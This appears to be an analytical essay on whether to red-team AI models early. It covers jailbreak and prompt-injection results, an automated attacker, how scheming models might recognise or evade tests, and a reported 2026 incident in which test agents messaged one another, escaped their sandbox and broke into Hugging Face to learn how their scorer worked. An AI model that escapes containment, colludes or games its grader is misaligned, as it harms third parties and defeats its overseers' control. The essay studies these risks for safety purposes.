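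$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

If random search finds no working attack, the success rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent. FAR.AI's techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so as many as 300,000 combinations could work even if the search finds none. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, and these are often stronger.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI attributes the best safeguards, those of Anthropic and OpenAI, to more than a year of steady investment in several layers of defence. The two companies' previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had also resisted every attack, which fits this explanation. But four models are a small sample. Even if investment made no difference, the two companies that had invested longest would take the top two places by chance one time in six. Anthropic and OpenAI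 may also have been more willing to inconvenience users, or may have cared more about this kind of misuse.

Tests within a single model are better evidence, because the company and the model's general ability stay the same. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that AISI's red team needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes the difference to the company's work on preventing biological misuse. In a contest that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, general capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness between models. So far, models have not reliably become harder to misuse simply by becoming more capable.

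Over six months, the time AISI needed to break a leading model's safeguards against biological misuse rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AISI says differences in robustness usually come from the effort and resources companies put into their defences.

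This is decent evidence that investment works, but it doesn't show that every company must invest early. FAR.AI says the defences that would close the gaps it found are publicly documented, and that other companies already use them. A company that starts late can copy them and skip much of the early work. But somebody had to develop those defences first, and publishing them doesn't ensure that others will use them, as the results for Grok and Gemini show.

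In Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 tests of how models behave as agents, robustness against one danger is a poor guide to behaviour in another. Gray Swan counted how often models give way to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. According to iAfrica, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, giving way 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attacks, and an open model from Nvidia did worst, at 94.3 per cent. But another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, exploited loopholes in its tasks 62.8 per cent of the time, against 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

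The tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. iAfrica's account, which relies on TechCrunch's reporting, gives no figure for this. The finding is compatible with FAR.AI's July result, because FAR.AI used fixed sequences of prompts and did not let an attacker persist and adapt, though someone planning a weapon would presumably persist.

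### GPT-Red and the value of human practice

OpenAI has tried to build a tool that will remain useful by improving along with its targets. The tool, GPT-Red, is a language model that attacks other language models, mainly by prompt injection. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, OpenAI's researchers started with a model untrained as an attacker and had it play many rounds against several defenders. The rounds took place in simulated settings such as web browsing, email and programming, and both the attacker and the defenders improved. This is self-play, the method game-playing programs use to improve by playing against themselves or one another.

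Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, says that when more capable models arrive, OpenAI "will have already designed the system that can discover new modes of attack". On this view, OpenAI can keep using the training method and simulated settings after GPT-Red itself is out of date.

The early results are encouraging. When OpenAI repeated a 2025 experiment in which people had attacked an early version of GPT-5, GPT-Red found more effective attacks than they had. OpenAI also tried some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks on its own models, and more than 90 per cent worked on GPT-5 but fewer than 23 per cent on GPT-5.6. However, GPT-5.6 had trained against GPT-Red, so the improvement may partly be specific to GPT-Red's attacks. A better test would use attackers that GPT-5.6 had not trained against. Testing whether the method works for later models would require using it to produce an attacker for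 a stronger model and checking whether that attacker finds the model's weaknesses before outsiders do.

If a stronger model can do the red teaming, the hours that people spent practising on weak ones look less valuable. A developer could wait, then train an attacker from its newest model. The simple model of when to start allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. Suppose automated attackers cut the time needed to build tests and safeguards from 18 months to 6, and leave everything else unchanged. Starting now then avoids

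$$0.5 \times 6 + 3 = 6$$

unprepared months on average, instead of 10, for the same 30 months of programme cost. The monthly loss from being unprepared must be more than 5 times the programme's monthly cost to justify starting now, where before it had to be more than 3 times. Automation on this scale weakens the case for an early start without removing it.

GPT-Red may not save that much time, because OpenAI's researchers worked on it for more than a year with very large computing resources. It is also poor at attacks that use images or take several turns of conversation. People find some failures that it misses, and OpenAI sometimes gives it an attack devised by a person and asks for every variation. At about the same time as GPT-Red found its most novel attack, a separate team of researchers found a closely related one during a contest that OpenAI had organised. OpenAI claims that GPT-Red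 was first, but people could still find much the same attack themselves.

People also have to decide what counts as a failure and which settings to simulate. The models GPT-Red trained against learned to resist hostile instructions, but that training doesn't obviously help when a model does something harmful while pursuing its assigned task, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face (see *Tests that caused harm themselves*). Practice at deciding what to search for is more likely to stay useful than practice at searching for attack wording by hand, which will probably lose much of its value.

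### Organisations and trained people

FAR.AI's figures also show that experience still helps considerably. On Grok 4.5, 77 per cent of the experts' combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3 per cent of random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 46 and 1.8 per cent. The experts had not tailored their combinations to any of the models, so their knowledge applied to more than one. They concentrated on a few effective techniques, while random search wasted attempts on useless ones.

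The same knowledge produced nothing against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues also found that experts and random search succeeded in much the same places, so the experts were exploiting known weaknesses better rather than discovering new kinds. Random search is also a very weak baseline, and the relevant comparison for a developer in 2026 is between an expert and a trained attacker such as GPT-Red.

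Red-teaming organisations have lasted through several generations of models. Davies said in December 2025 that his team had been attacking safeguards for two years, and had responded to each improvement in defences with more sophisticated attacks. It had worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic on its filters. Gray Swan also attacked early versions of Anthropic's filters, and has since published comparisons of much stronger models. In a contest that Gray Swan ran with AISI, five people tied for the lead with 924 successful attacks each, so developers can now hire from a pool of people with a track record.

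An established red team has advantages that last after a particular attack stops working, such as secure access to unreleased models and working relationships with developers. A new team would have to build these. It is harder to tell whether experience itself makes red teamers better, because the people who stay may always have been the most talented, and organisations that failed to keep up are easy to overlook.

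### From single answers to long tasks

Early red teaming mostly tested one answer at a time, but longer conversations can give quite different results. The network equipment company Cisco found that single prompts succeeded 2.19 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74 per cent of the time against GPT-5.4. Over several turns, the rates rose to 11.16 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 24.68 per cent for GPT-5.4. The models looked almost equally safe on single prompts, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often in longer exchanges. Cisco sells security products, so it has some interest in finding such weaknesses.

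Agents increase the number of opportunities further. Suppose an agent has a 2.3 per cent chance of giving way to each series of hidden instructions, the rate in Gray Swan's test for Gemini 4 Argon. If it meets 50 such series and the outcomes are independent, it will give way at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.977^{50} \approx 0.69$$

In practice the attacks won't be independent, and most agents will face far fewer of them. But a failure rate that is tolerable for a chatbot can be much too high for an agent that works unattended for weeks.

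An agent's actions matter more than its words because it can do damage during a test, as agents did in several incidents that Axios reported in 2026. Reading a chatbot's dangerous answer does no such damage, so early practice with chatbots taught testers little about keeping an agent contained.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A weak model that can't recognise a test can't behave differently during one, so practice on it never shows whether the tests would work on a model that can recognise them.

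Models now reason about tests in writing. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that cheat on tasks and explicitly consider how to fool the grader. It cites Thaman's finding that models wrote out a rationale in 72 per cent of the episodes in which they exploited a loophole. That figure measures how often models explained their cheating, and they may recognise tests much more or less often. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions would give only a minimum.

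Recognition matters most when testers are looking for scheming, since a scheming model would have a reason to behave well until the test ended. Buck Shlegeris sets out the difficulty in Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence*. He imagines a developer that thinks there is a 20 per cent chance its model is scheming. It wants a procedure that blocks 95 per cent of scheming models and only 10 per cent of honest ones. Out of 100 such models, 20 would be schemers and one of them would get through, along with 72 of the 80 honest models. The strength of the evidence from a clean result is the ratio

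$$\frac{P(\text{clean} \mid \text{honest})}{P(\text{clean} \mid \text{scheming})} = \frac{0.90}{0.05} = 18$$

Statisticians call this a Bayes factor. Shlegeris thinks behavioural red teaming might achieve a factor of 2, but that 10 would be really hard.

Evaluation awareness could produce a factor that low. Suppose that honest models always pass, and that a schemer fails unless it recognises the test. If schemers recognise the whole set of tests half the time, half of them pass, and the factor is only 2. For the factor to reach 20, schemers would have to fail to recognise the tests 95 per cent of the time. A developer would need to know that rate for the model it is testing, because a figure from an older model could be badly out of date.

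Shlegeris points out that a schemer could be very cautious about what it accepts as real. It might act only after seeing a million tokens of context that looked like work inside an AI company some months after its training, including new research papers and the results of experiments it had run. Testers could try to fake this, but it would take enormous effort, and they would struggle to be sure they had left no clues.

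A schemer that can't recognise tests could instead misbehave very rarely. Suppose testers try 10,000 inputs and users later supply 10 million, a ratio that Shlegeris considers affordable. If the model attempts something catastrophic on one input in a million, the tests have about a 1 per cent chance of catching it, but it will make about ten attempts in use. This strategy fails if the model will get only a few chances to cause a catastrophe, because if it passes up most of them, it may never act at all.

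Testers who search with enough determination will probably find terrible behaviour even in an honest model, because current models are easy to confuse. They then have to decide whether they caught a scheming model or tricked one that had no bad intentions, and Shlegeris doubts that they could tell reliably.

He points out that when developers train a model on the failures that attackers found, a scheming model may learn to distinguish test inputs from real ones, or to be more careful whenever an input looks artificial. A clean result on similar tests is then weaker evidence that the model isn't scheming. Adversarial training that protects against misuse can therefore make scheming harder to rule out, in which case some of what developers carry over from early red teaming is harmful.

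Shlegeris still wants developers to run behavioural tests, because the first schemers may be careless and catching one trying to escape would be very strong evidence of scheming. He advises a responsible developer in a hurry to do some behavioural red teaming but to put three times as much effort into other control techniques, which limit the damage a model could do even if it were scheming. He also co-wrote *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024), which sketches how a developer might argue from evaluations that scheming is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

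Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internal workings alone is unlikely to persuade a company to withdraw the model. This is another reason to keep behavioural tests. Even if they are poor at showing that a model is safe, they may be the best way to convince outsiders that one is dangerous.

In a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, Tom Davidson is more hopeful about what weaker models can contribute. He argues that if weak schemers play along to avoid suspicion, developers can use them for a great deal of intellectual work, including designing better tests for the next generation. To defeat those tests on its first attempt, a new model would have to be much smarter than the predecessor that had spent a long time designing them.

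The main question is whether the helper model does honest work. Shlegeris warns that a model generating test inputs for itself might deliberately leave clues in them, so developers may have to rely on other, possibly weaker models. If those models are trustworthy and the gap in ability is small, Davidson's plan could work well, and tools from one generation would carry over to the next. The plan is much less promising if the helper is also scheming or if one training run produces a very large jump in ability.

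## What early red teaming costs and what it displaces

The case for early red teaming rests on the assumption that its burdens are small compared with the loss it may avert. Developers publish few figures for what they spend on it, and most of those are small. The larger burdens are harder to quantify, and include delayed releases, the effect of the work on the people who do it, and the other work they could have done.

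### What the work costs

The computing for red teaming can be very cheap. *StealthBench* (2026) reports that 771 runs, in which eight models tried to break into prepared systems, cost $345, or about 45 cents each, including scoring by a panel of three models. *AgenticRed* (2026) describes a search that evolves automated attackers over ten generations and costs roughly $500 to $1,000, nearly all of it for five days' use of three processors. OpenAI must have spent far more on GPT-Red, the automated attacker its researchers worked on for over a year.

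Specialists' time costs more, but developers rarely say how much. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and DeepMind's Gopher. Organisers who hired crowd workers usually published their costs, such as the hourly rate, and these workers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task. Organisers who used specialists published no costs, although in two cases testing lasted six or seven months before release. None of the six fully accounted for the money spent. Feffer and colleagues point out that such figures would be fairly safe to publish, and that outsiders need them to tell whether they could afford the same work.

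Prizes for red teaming come to little per hour of work. The $95,000 that Anthropic paid in the first trial of its constitutional classifiers works out at about $20 for each of the estimated 4,720 hours people spent attacking them. In the public contest that followed, the figure was about $15, and four of the 339 participants received all of the money. Gillespie and colleagues write that invited experts, more than 50 of whom helped OpenAI test GPT-4, receive prestige, job opportunities or free use of the company's models instead of cash. A company that looks only at its own spending will therefore underestimate how much labour the testing takes, because unpaid testers do much of it.

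In 2023 Barnes accepted that her team's tests were expensive but saw little need to make them cheaper, because a developer spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training could afford to spend a few per cent of that on testing.

A few per cent can mean very different sums. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites an estimate of $41 million for GPT-4's training run, 3 per cent of which is $1.2 million. It also cites a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that training a leading model in 2024 would cost around $1 billion, 3 per cent of which is $30 million. If a specialist costs $400,000 a year (an invented figure), the smaller sum pays for three people for a year and the larger one for 75. A developer might struggle to find 75 people who are good enough. The largest developers are therefore probably short of experienced people rather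 than money, and starting early helps with that in a way that a bigger budget later may not. A few per cent of the budget of a small company that adapts somebody else's model may not pay for even one tester, and Gillespie and colleagues expect such companies to turn to specialist firms.

Delay may cost more than all of this, though it is hard to measure. Six months of testing alongside other preparations might delay a release by a week or not at all, and practising on a model already on sale delays nothing. OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 were clearly costly, but they involved a model near or past a danger threshold, so they are poor evidence of what practising on a weak model costs.

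### The strain on testers

A model too weak to cause a catastrophe can still produce material that distresses the person testing it. According to Gillespie and colleagues, a tester may have to study a hate group's language, pose as a harasser or a sex trafficker, plan what that person would ask for, and then read the answer closely enough to judge how harmful it is.

Content moderators also read such material all day, and many suffer for it. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red teaming adds a further strain, because moderators review what other people have made while red teamers help to create it. Some of their evidence is only distantly related, such as studies of soldiers who have killed and of slaughterhouse workers. A closer parallel is a virtual reality experiment in which participants who gave electric shocks to a simulated learner showed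 signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The effect was weaker, but still present, when she communicated only by text.

*AURA* (2024) reports a survey of 67 people who moderate content, label data or red-team models, along with 22 interviews. The nine red teamers in the survey were exposed to harmful content for a median of 15 hours a week, whereas most respondents spent 30 to 40 hours a week on it. Across all respondents, nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare, and sleep was on average between fair and good. People with more weekly exposure slept worse, but exposure accounts for only about 13 per cent of the variation in sleep quality (a correlation of 0.357). The interviews are more worrying, because some people described guilt and lasting hypervigilance, and those who were better at getting a model to misbehave could feel worse about having done it.

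Nine red teamers are too few to show how common any of this is. The survey recruited people through employers and personal contacts, so it probably missed those who had already left because of the work.

Working conditions seem to matter a great deal. For its early tests, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic warned crowd workers about what they might see, told them to stay within their own tolerance for risk, and paid them for their time instead of setting quotas. The workers generally enjoyed the task. But low use of support doesn't prove that testers are fine. Gillespie and colleagues criticise organisers who called an event safe because nobody had used the therapists on call, since testers may avoid therapists because of stigma or may not realise that they need help.

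The strain of early red teaming depends more on the subject than on the model's capability. Looking for flaws in computer code is presumably less upsetting than looking for sexual material about children, even though the code may be far more dangerous. Strain can also reduce the skill that practice is supposed to build. One person interviewed for *AURA* said becoming hardened to harmful content could cloud a worker's judgement. Testers who leave also take their experience with them.

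Developers can spare people some exposure to harmful content by automating attacks. One interviewee felt better using prepared prompts because they hadn't had to think of them. Gillespie and colleagues warn that automation may also make the remaining workers less visible and draw money away from supporting them.

### Why critics call it security theatre

Security theatre makes people feel safer without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues think red teaming comes close to this when companies and governments present it as an answer to every worry about a model. They surveyed six red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers, and found no agreement on what red teaming is, who should do it or what testers should report.

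All six exercises found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. Only three resulted in published examples of the harmful behaviour. The fixes were often described too vaguely for an outsider to tell whether they had worked. Crowd workers with little time kept returning to whatever kind of harm was easiest to produce, much as Redwood's contractors kept reusing the same few tactics, so harder kinds may have gone untested.

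The models in these cases dated from 2023 or earlier, and almost nobody thought they could cause a catastrophe. Developers may have been right to release them after some repairs, so the lack of cancelled releases is weaker evidence that red teaming is theatre than it seems. Later tests did affect developers' decisions, including the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Feffer and colleagues also found that in all their cases, red teaming had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They want developers to keep red teaming, alongside other kinds of evaluation, and to report it much more fully.

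A clean result can also give false comfort when the harm is rare. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates the most that a single result can change someone's beliefs for a given testing budget. If a harm is common enough, a clean result on a benchmark of modest size is strong evidence that the model is safe, and is more informative than one reproduced failure. If the harm is rarer, no ordinary benchmark of practical size can provide strong enough evidence.

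A simple calculation shows how quickly the cost rises. Suppose a tester wants a clean result to be 20 times as likely from a model that never fails as from one that fails with probability $p$ on each run. If the runs are independent, the tester needs $n$ runs, where

$$(1-p)^n = \frac{1}{20}, \qquad n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

At the price of a run in *StealthBench*, the cost would be as follows.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed | Cost at 45 cents a run |
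|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | about $1,300 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | about $1.3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | about $1.3 billion |

A developer that spent $30 million on such tests, or 3 per cent of the cost of a $1 billion training run, could rule out failure rates above about 1 in 22 million. That rate would be excellent for most products, but a model that answers a billion requests could still fail dozens of times. In practice the tests would rule out less than this, because test runs resemble one another and so aren't independent.

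Adversaries need fewer runs because they look where failures are likely. But Kaur shows that the same limit applies to them, and that an attack's success rate is the wrong measure of its value as evidence. An attack that works on every model doesn't help a tester tell safe models from dangerous ones.

Another criticism is that testers often examine the model apart from the product around it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) points out that military red teams challenged plans before anyone carried them out, whereas most AI red teams attack something a company has already built. The paper argues that red teams should be involved from the first proposal, when someone can still ask whether the problem needs AI at all, until the system's retirement. At each stage the team would examine the data, connected software, users and organisation as well as the model.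 The paper adds that developers must track and fix what the red team finds, or the work is "merely a performative exercise".

Testers who look only at the model can miss flaws in the software around it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how testers at Microsoft extracted private data from an application in three steps. They first wrote prompts in a language for which AI models have little training data, which got the application to reveal its internal functions. They then used hidden instructions to make it write a script that called those functions, and finally ran the script to extract the data. In another case, a video-processing product contained an outdated component that let an attacker reach internal systems with a specially made video file. Testers wouldn't have found that flaw by prompting the model, and improving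 the model's behavior wouldn't have fixed it.

### Whether early practice cures these faults

A defender of red teaming can answer that these are faults of poor practice. Companies could test whole products, publish what they left untested, and check their repairs. If so, practising while models are weak might be the best way to improve, because mistakes still do little harm, but it might also give companies time to get used to bad methods.

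Some evidence suggests that practice helps. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018 to look mainly for conventional security flaws and ways to fool older machine-learning models. The team later began to test for harmful content, imitate ordinary users as well as attackers, and automate part of its work. Anthropic's first trial of its filters exposed faults in the grading early enough to correct them.

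Gillespie and colleagues recall that social media platforms first relied on their own engineers and other employees to decide what was harmful. The early approach was roughly to take down whatever made staff feel bad, and platforms that worked this way often underestimated harm to women and to racial and sexual minorities. AI companies have begun in a similar way, with private lists of harms and little outside scrutiny. A company that practises on its own list for five years may become very good at finding those harms while remaining unaware of others.

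Practice probably cures faults that testers soon notice and that the company wants to fix, such as a loophole in grading or a tool that misses obvious attacks. It is much less likely to cure faults that are convenient for the company. Feffer and colleagues note that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release because of its conflicting interests, while an outside team that would recommend it usually has no power to enforce it. Neither problem has much to do with skill, so more practice won't solve it. (*Rules that decide when a model must be tested* covers attempts to do so by other means.)

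Majumdar and colleagues admit that their remedy would require different parts of an organisation to work together in new ways, that methods from computer security may not suit systems that respond unpredictably, and that much of the necessary software doesn't exist yet. A company that wants to test the whole system around a dangerous model in a few years' time therefore has a reason to work through these problems on a harmless model first.

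### When present systems already do harm

The first premise of the case for early red teaming is only that present-day systems can't cause a catastrophe. This can be true even while they encourage self-harm or help a fraudster empty someone's bank account. Some critics object to calling such systems harmless, but their real disagreement is often about priorities. They argue that people who are suffering now should not have to wait while testers prepare for dangers that may never arise.

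Gillespie and colleagues complain that much red teaming focuses more on "ungrounded, existential risks" than on current problems. They give no count, and the survey by Feffer and colleagues doesn't obviously support them. Of its 104 papers, 69 dealt only with risks whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with risks that everybody agrees are unacceptable, such as leaking private information or writing insecure code. Feffer and colleagues thought the disputed risks were getting too much attention. Their categories don't separate present from future dangers, but much of the work they surveyed clearly concerned harms that models could already cause.

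In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, written for the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask whose interests red teaming protects and who gets to define bad behaviour. They drew on 26 interviews and observed three public red-teaming events. At the events, people could test only systems that companies had already built, and had no say in systems still under development. Singh and colleagues see value in the events as public education, but they would start from people's everyday experience of harm and use it early in development.

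Public red teaming also burdens its participants. When a company asks people from marginalised groups to show how a model insults them, the work is painful and often unpaid, and the company may then ignore the results.

Bullwinkel and colleagues offer more practical reasons to look at likely harm. By October 2024, their team at Microsoft had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. They advise testers to begin with what could go wrong for real people and work backwards to the attacks that might cause it. The same language model is a much greater risk when it summarises patients' records than when it helps someone write fiction. They also suggest that testers imitate people who mean no harm. The team talked to a chatbot as a user who had lost a loved one or was thinking about self-harm. To check an image generator for gender bias, the team requested 50 images for each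 prompt about people such as a secretary and a boss, then labelled the genders by hand. They think it is probably worse for an ordinary user to receive harmful content by accident than for an attacker to obtain it deliberately.

One of their lessons seems to count against testing weak models for advanced dangers. A large model may obey a harmful request written in Base64, the encoding Barnes used as an example of a harmless ability. A small model may not understand Base64, so trying such attacks on it would "likely be a waste of resources".

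Early red teaming is useful practice for testers only if the model is capable enough to fail in the relevant way, though the failure needn't do serious damage. Testers who send encoded requests to a model that can't read them learn nothing about which requests work, so the exercise can't be justified as training. Redwood's injury filter had a similar defect. It often failed because it hadn't understood the text.

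Testing for present harms and preparing for later ones overlap most where today's models already fail in ways that stronger models might exploit or suffer from. Microsoft's team connected a language model to speech software and showed that it could run a telephone scam without human help. The test covered a harm that already exists and gave the team practice at judging how well a model can manipulate someone. Similarly, an attacker can hide instructions in emails to steal data from an assistant today, and could use the same method to take over a more powerful agent later. Testing for present and future harms can also share software for generating attacks and support for testers.

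Measuring the image generator's gender bias is worthwhile, but it teaches testers little about adversaries because nobody is attacking the model.

The two aims compete mainly for security engineers and people who are good at attacking models in general. They compete less for subject experts, since a virologist who helps test laboratory protocols is unlikely to be needed for a test of how a chatbot treats a grieving user. They also compete for the developers who have to repair what the testers find. Microsoft's red team only identifies problems and leaves the repairs to product teams, which may have time for only a few before a release.

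### What else the testers could do

Even if red teaming is useful, the same people might do more good elsewhere. They could work on alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend), on interpretability (studying what happens inside a model), or on protecting a company's computers from thieves.

Some people who work on AI safety think researchers have already shown often enough that a current model's good behaviour is easy to break, so another demonstration is worth little more than another jailbreak. They think it would be more useful to learn whether a misaligned model could remain in use and gain power, and capability evaluations may answer that better than more attempts to make the model misbehave. This is a good objection to repetitive red teaming, but a much weaker one to the kind of testing Barnes's team did, because the team was investigating almost exactly that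 question.

Barnes's hope that good evaluations could delay a dangerous deployment by about a year offers a rough way to compare testing with alignment work. Suppose $m$ people spend $t$ years building tests, and that this raises the chance of delaying deployment by $D$ years by $q$. If $N$ alignment researchers could use the extra time, the tests provide more alignment work than they displace when

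$$q\,N\,D > m\,t$$

With ten testers working for three years, 300 alignment researchers and a delay of one year, $q$ must be more than 10 per cent. With only 60 alignment researchers, it must be more than 50 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the formula treats every researcher as equally productive. It also leaves out the help capable models might give with alignment research during the extra year, which Barnes thought could be considerable. Still, the formula shows that the case depends heavily on whether anybody would act on the tests. If the company would release the model anyway, or a competitor would release an equally dangerous one the next month, $q$ is close to zero and the testers' time would have been better spent on other work.

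The case for moving security specialists is stronger. Microsoft's team found the outdated video component by red teaming, but a cheaper, routine check for old software should have found it too. A company that hasn't done such checks would probably gain more from them than from inventive attacks on its model. Security also limits the damage when a test misses something, because a dangerous model is easier to control if nobody can steal it.

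Interpretability research, like capability testing, could speed up AI progress. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a forum post about whether to work at leading AI companies, warns that a deep understanding of how neural networks function could also make them more efficient. A company that moves people from red teaming to interpretability may therefore face much the same risk, and Hendrycks's demand that researchers measure such effects applies to both kinds of work. Redwood Research also doubts that evidence from a model's internals would by itself persuade a company to withdraw the model, which is another reason not to move everyone.

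The choice is also rarely all or nothing. The first few testers at a company will probably find more than the next few, so a company with forty safety researchers and no red team should almost certainly have some of them attack models, though this doesn't justify assigning thirty. If the only two jobs were behavioural red teaming and other control techniques, Shlegeris's advice to put three times as much effort into the latter would mean ten testers and thirty people on the other techniques. He was writing about scheming, though, and a company more worried about misuse might reasonably put a larger share into red teaming. People's abilities also matter, since someone who is excellent at attacking models may be a mediocre alignment researcher.

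### Whether testing spreads dangerous abilities

Testers who try to make a model do something dangerous may also help other people do it, as Barnes feared. For example, news that a model had scammed somebody in a test might encourage a criminal to try the same thing, or a startup to build a product that uses the same ability.

She saw a related problem with publishing scores for dangerous abilities, since some people will try to raise a score simply because it is a number. The forum post about working at AI companies makes a similar point about developers, who can use tests of these abilities as targets "in pursuit of marketable performance gains". This is plausible because many of the abilities have ordinary uses. A model that completes long hacking tasks, for example, is probably better at other long programming tasks too. When a test costs 45 cents a run, a developer can afford to use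 it for training as well as measurement.

Barnes's team kept its techniques private by default, and she answered that the team added little to what AI companies and the public were already doing. She also thought it might be better for evaluators to discover a dangerous ability before someone who just wanted to build something exciting did.

This was a reasonable answer for a small team in 2023, but it gets weaker as testers improve. Early practice is supposed to produce teams that are the best in the world at drawing out a model's abilities, and those teams can no longer say that others would have found the same methods anyway. The argument also has little bearing on tests run inside AI companies, where the people improving the next model may work close to the testers. Tests that cause damage directly are a separate problem (see *Tests that caused harm themselves*).

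Secrecy also has a drawback, because other testers can't learn from work they can't see. Microsoft released PyRIT, its software for automating attacks, for anyone to use. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that PyRIT can use a model without safeguards to jailbreak another model automatically, but they judged that it would help defenders enough to justify the risk. Simple manual attacks already worked on most models, so PyRIT probably helped attackers less than it would have if models had been hard to break.

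Testers can publish some details of a test and withhold others. Disclosing what the test cost, who took part and which dangers it left out usually doesn't help attackers. Publishing methods is riskier, though less so when the model is weak. The organisers of one exercise that Feffer and colleagues examined released a dataset of 38,961 attacks on early language models. At the time, attackers could use it to get little more than offensive text, and other researchers gained a large collection to study. It would be far more dangerous to release a comparable collection of working attacks on a model that can break into hardened computer systems. Even the old attacks carry some risk, because attackers can adapt them to later models.

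## Tests that caused harm themselves

Early practice has little downside only if the tests themselves do no harm. ARC had to consider this in 2023, when it tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire money. In an online discussion of that work, a member of ARC judged the tests much less likely to lead to an AI takeover than releasing GPT-4, let alone training GPT-5. The member thought that underestimating a model posed a far larger risk than causing an accident while testing it, and that careful testers could make the gap enormous.

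An ARC researcher watched each step of the tests and could stop GPT-4 before it did anything unsafe. When GPT-4 tried to trick somebody into giving up a password, the target was either a person who had agreed to take part or an employee playing the role. Sometimes the testers told the model that an illegal step had worked, to see what it would try next. GPT-4 also dealt with hired workers who didn't know about the test, but a researcher pasted its messages into the chat and would have taken over if a message had been likely to upset anyone.

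ARC's evaluation team also appointed a committee to oversee its work. METR's *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee* gives two reasons: spreading methods could be dangerous, which also worried Barnes, and poorly supervised experiments could cause harm. The committee could advise the team and criticise it publicly, but could not make binding decisions.

The team promised to impose risks only when they were small compared with those AI developers imposed, and when the benefits justified them. The first condition gets looser as developers take bigger risks, because a test that adds 1 per cent to a developer's risk looks small however large that risk is. Another participant in the 2023 discussion worried that testers might not have committed in advance to stop once models became frightening enough.

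### Why the same leak gets more dangerous

Testers usually run an agent in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from other systems. A hole in the sandbox can go unnoticed for years because weak agents don't find it or can't use it. In Barnes's tests, text-davinci-003 tended to delete the files it needed to keep running, so an open route to the internet would hardly have mattered. A stronger agent may find such a route while looking for help with its task, and use it.

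A clean record with weak agents is therefore poor evidence that a sandbox is secure. As an invented example, suppose a weak agent escapes through a particular hole in one run out of a million, and a strong agent does so in one run out of a hundred. Ten thousand runs with the weak agent have a 99 per cent chance of producing no escapes, while ten thousand with the strong agent will produce about 100.

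Testers also run far more agents than in 2023, when a researcher could step through a task with GPT-4. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in one set of experiments that July, too many for people to watch individually.

METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before their public release, so testing them just before release does not adequately manage the risk. OpenAI accepted a similar point in August 2026, after direct experience of the problem. It wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

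### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the cyber abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a research model that it had trained to be unusually persistent and never intended to release. It used ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in prepared software. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without direct internet access and get any software it needed from an internal store.

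The agents used the store to leave one another messages, then exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, partly with login details its users had accidentally exposed. OpenAI reports in its technical account that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its computing infrastructure. They also misused a customer's account at a company OpenAI doesn't name, and an application belonging to a customer of the cloud service Modal. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or products.

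OpenAI invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. The three found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

The agents were trying to get a passing score. They had already worked out how to produce the secret strings that counted as answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the strings. METR concluded that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI described them as looking for solutions online. METR believes OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents expected.

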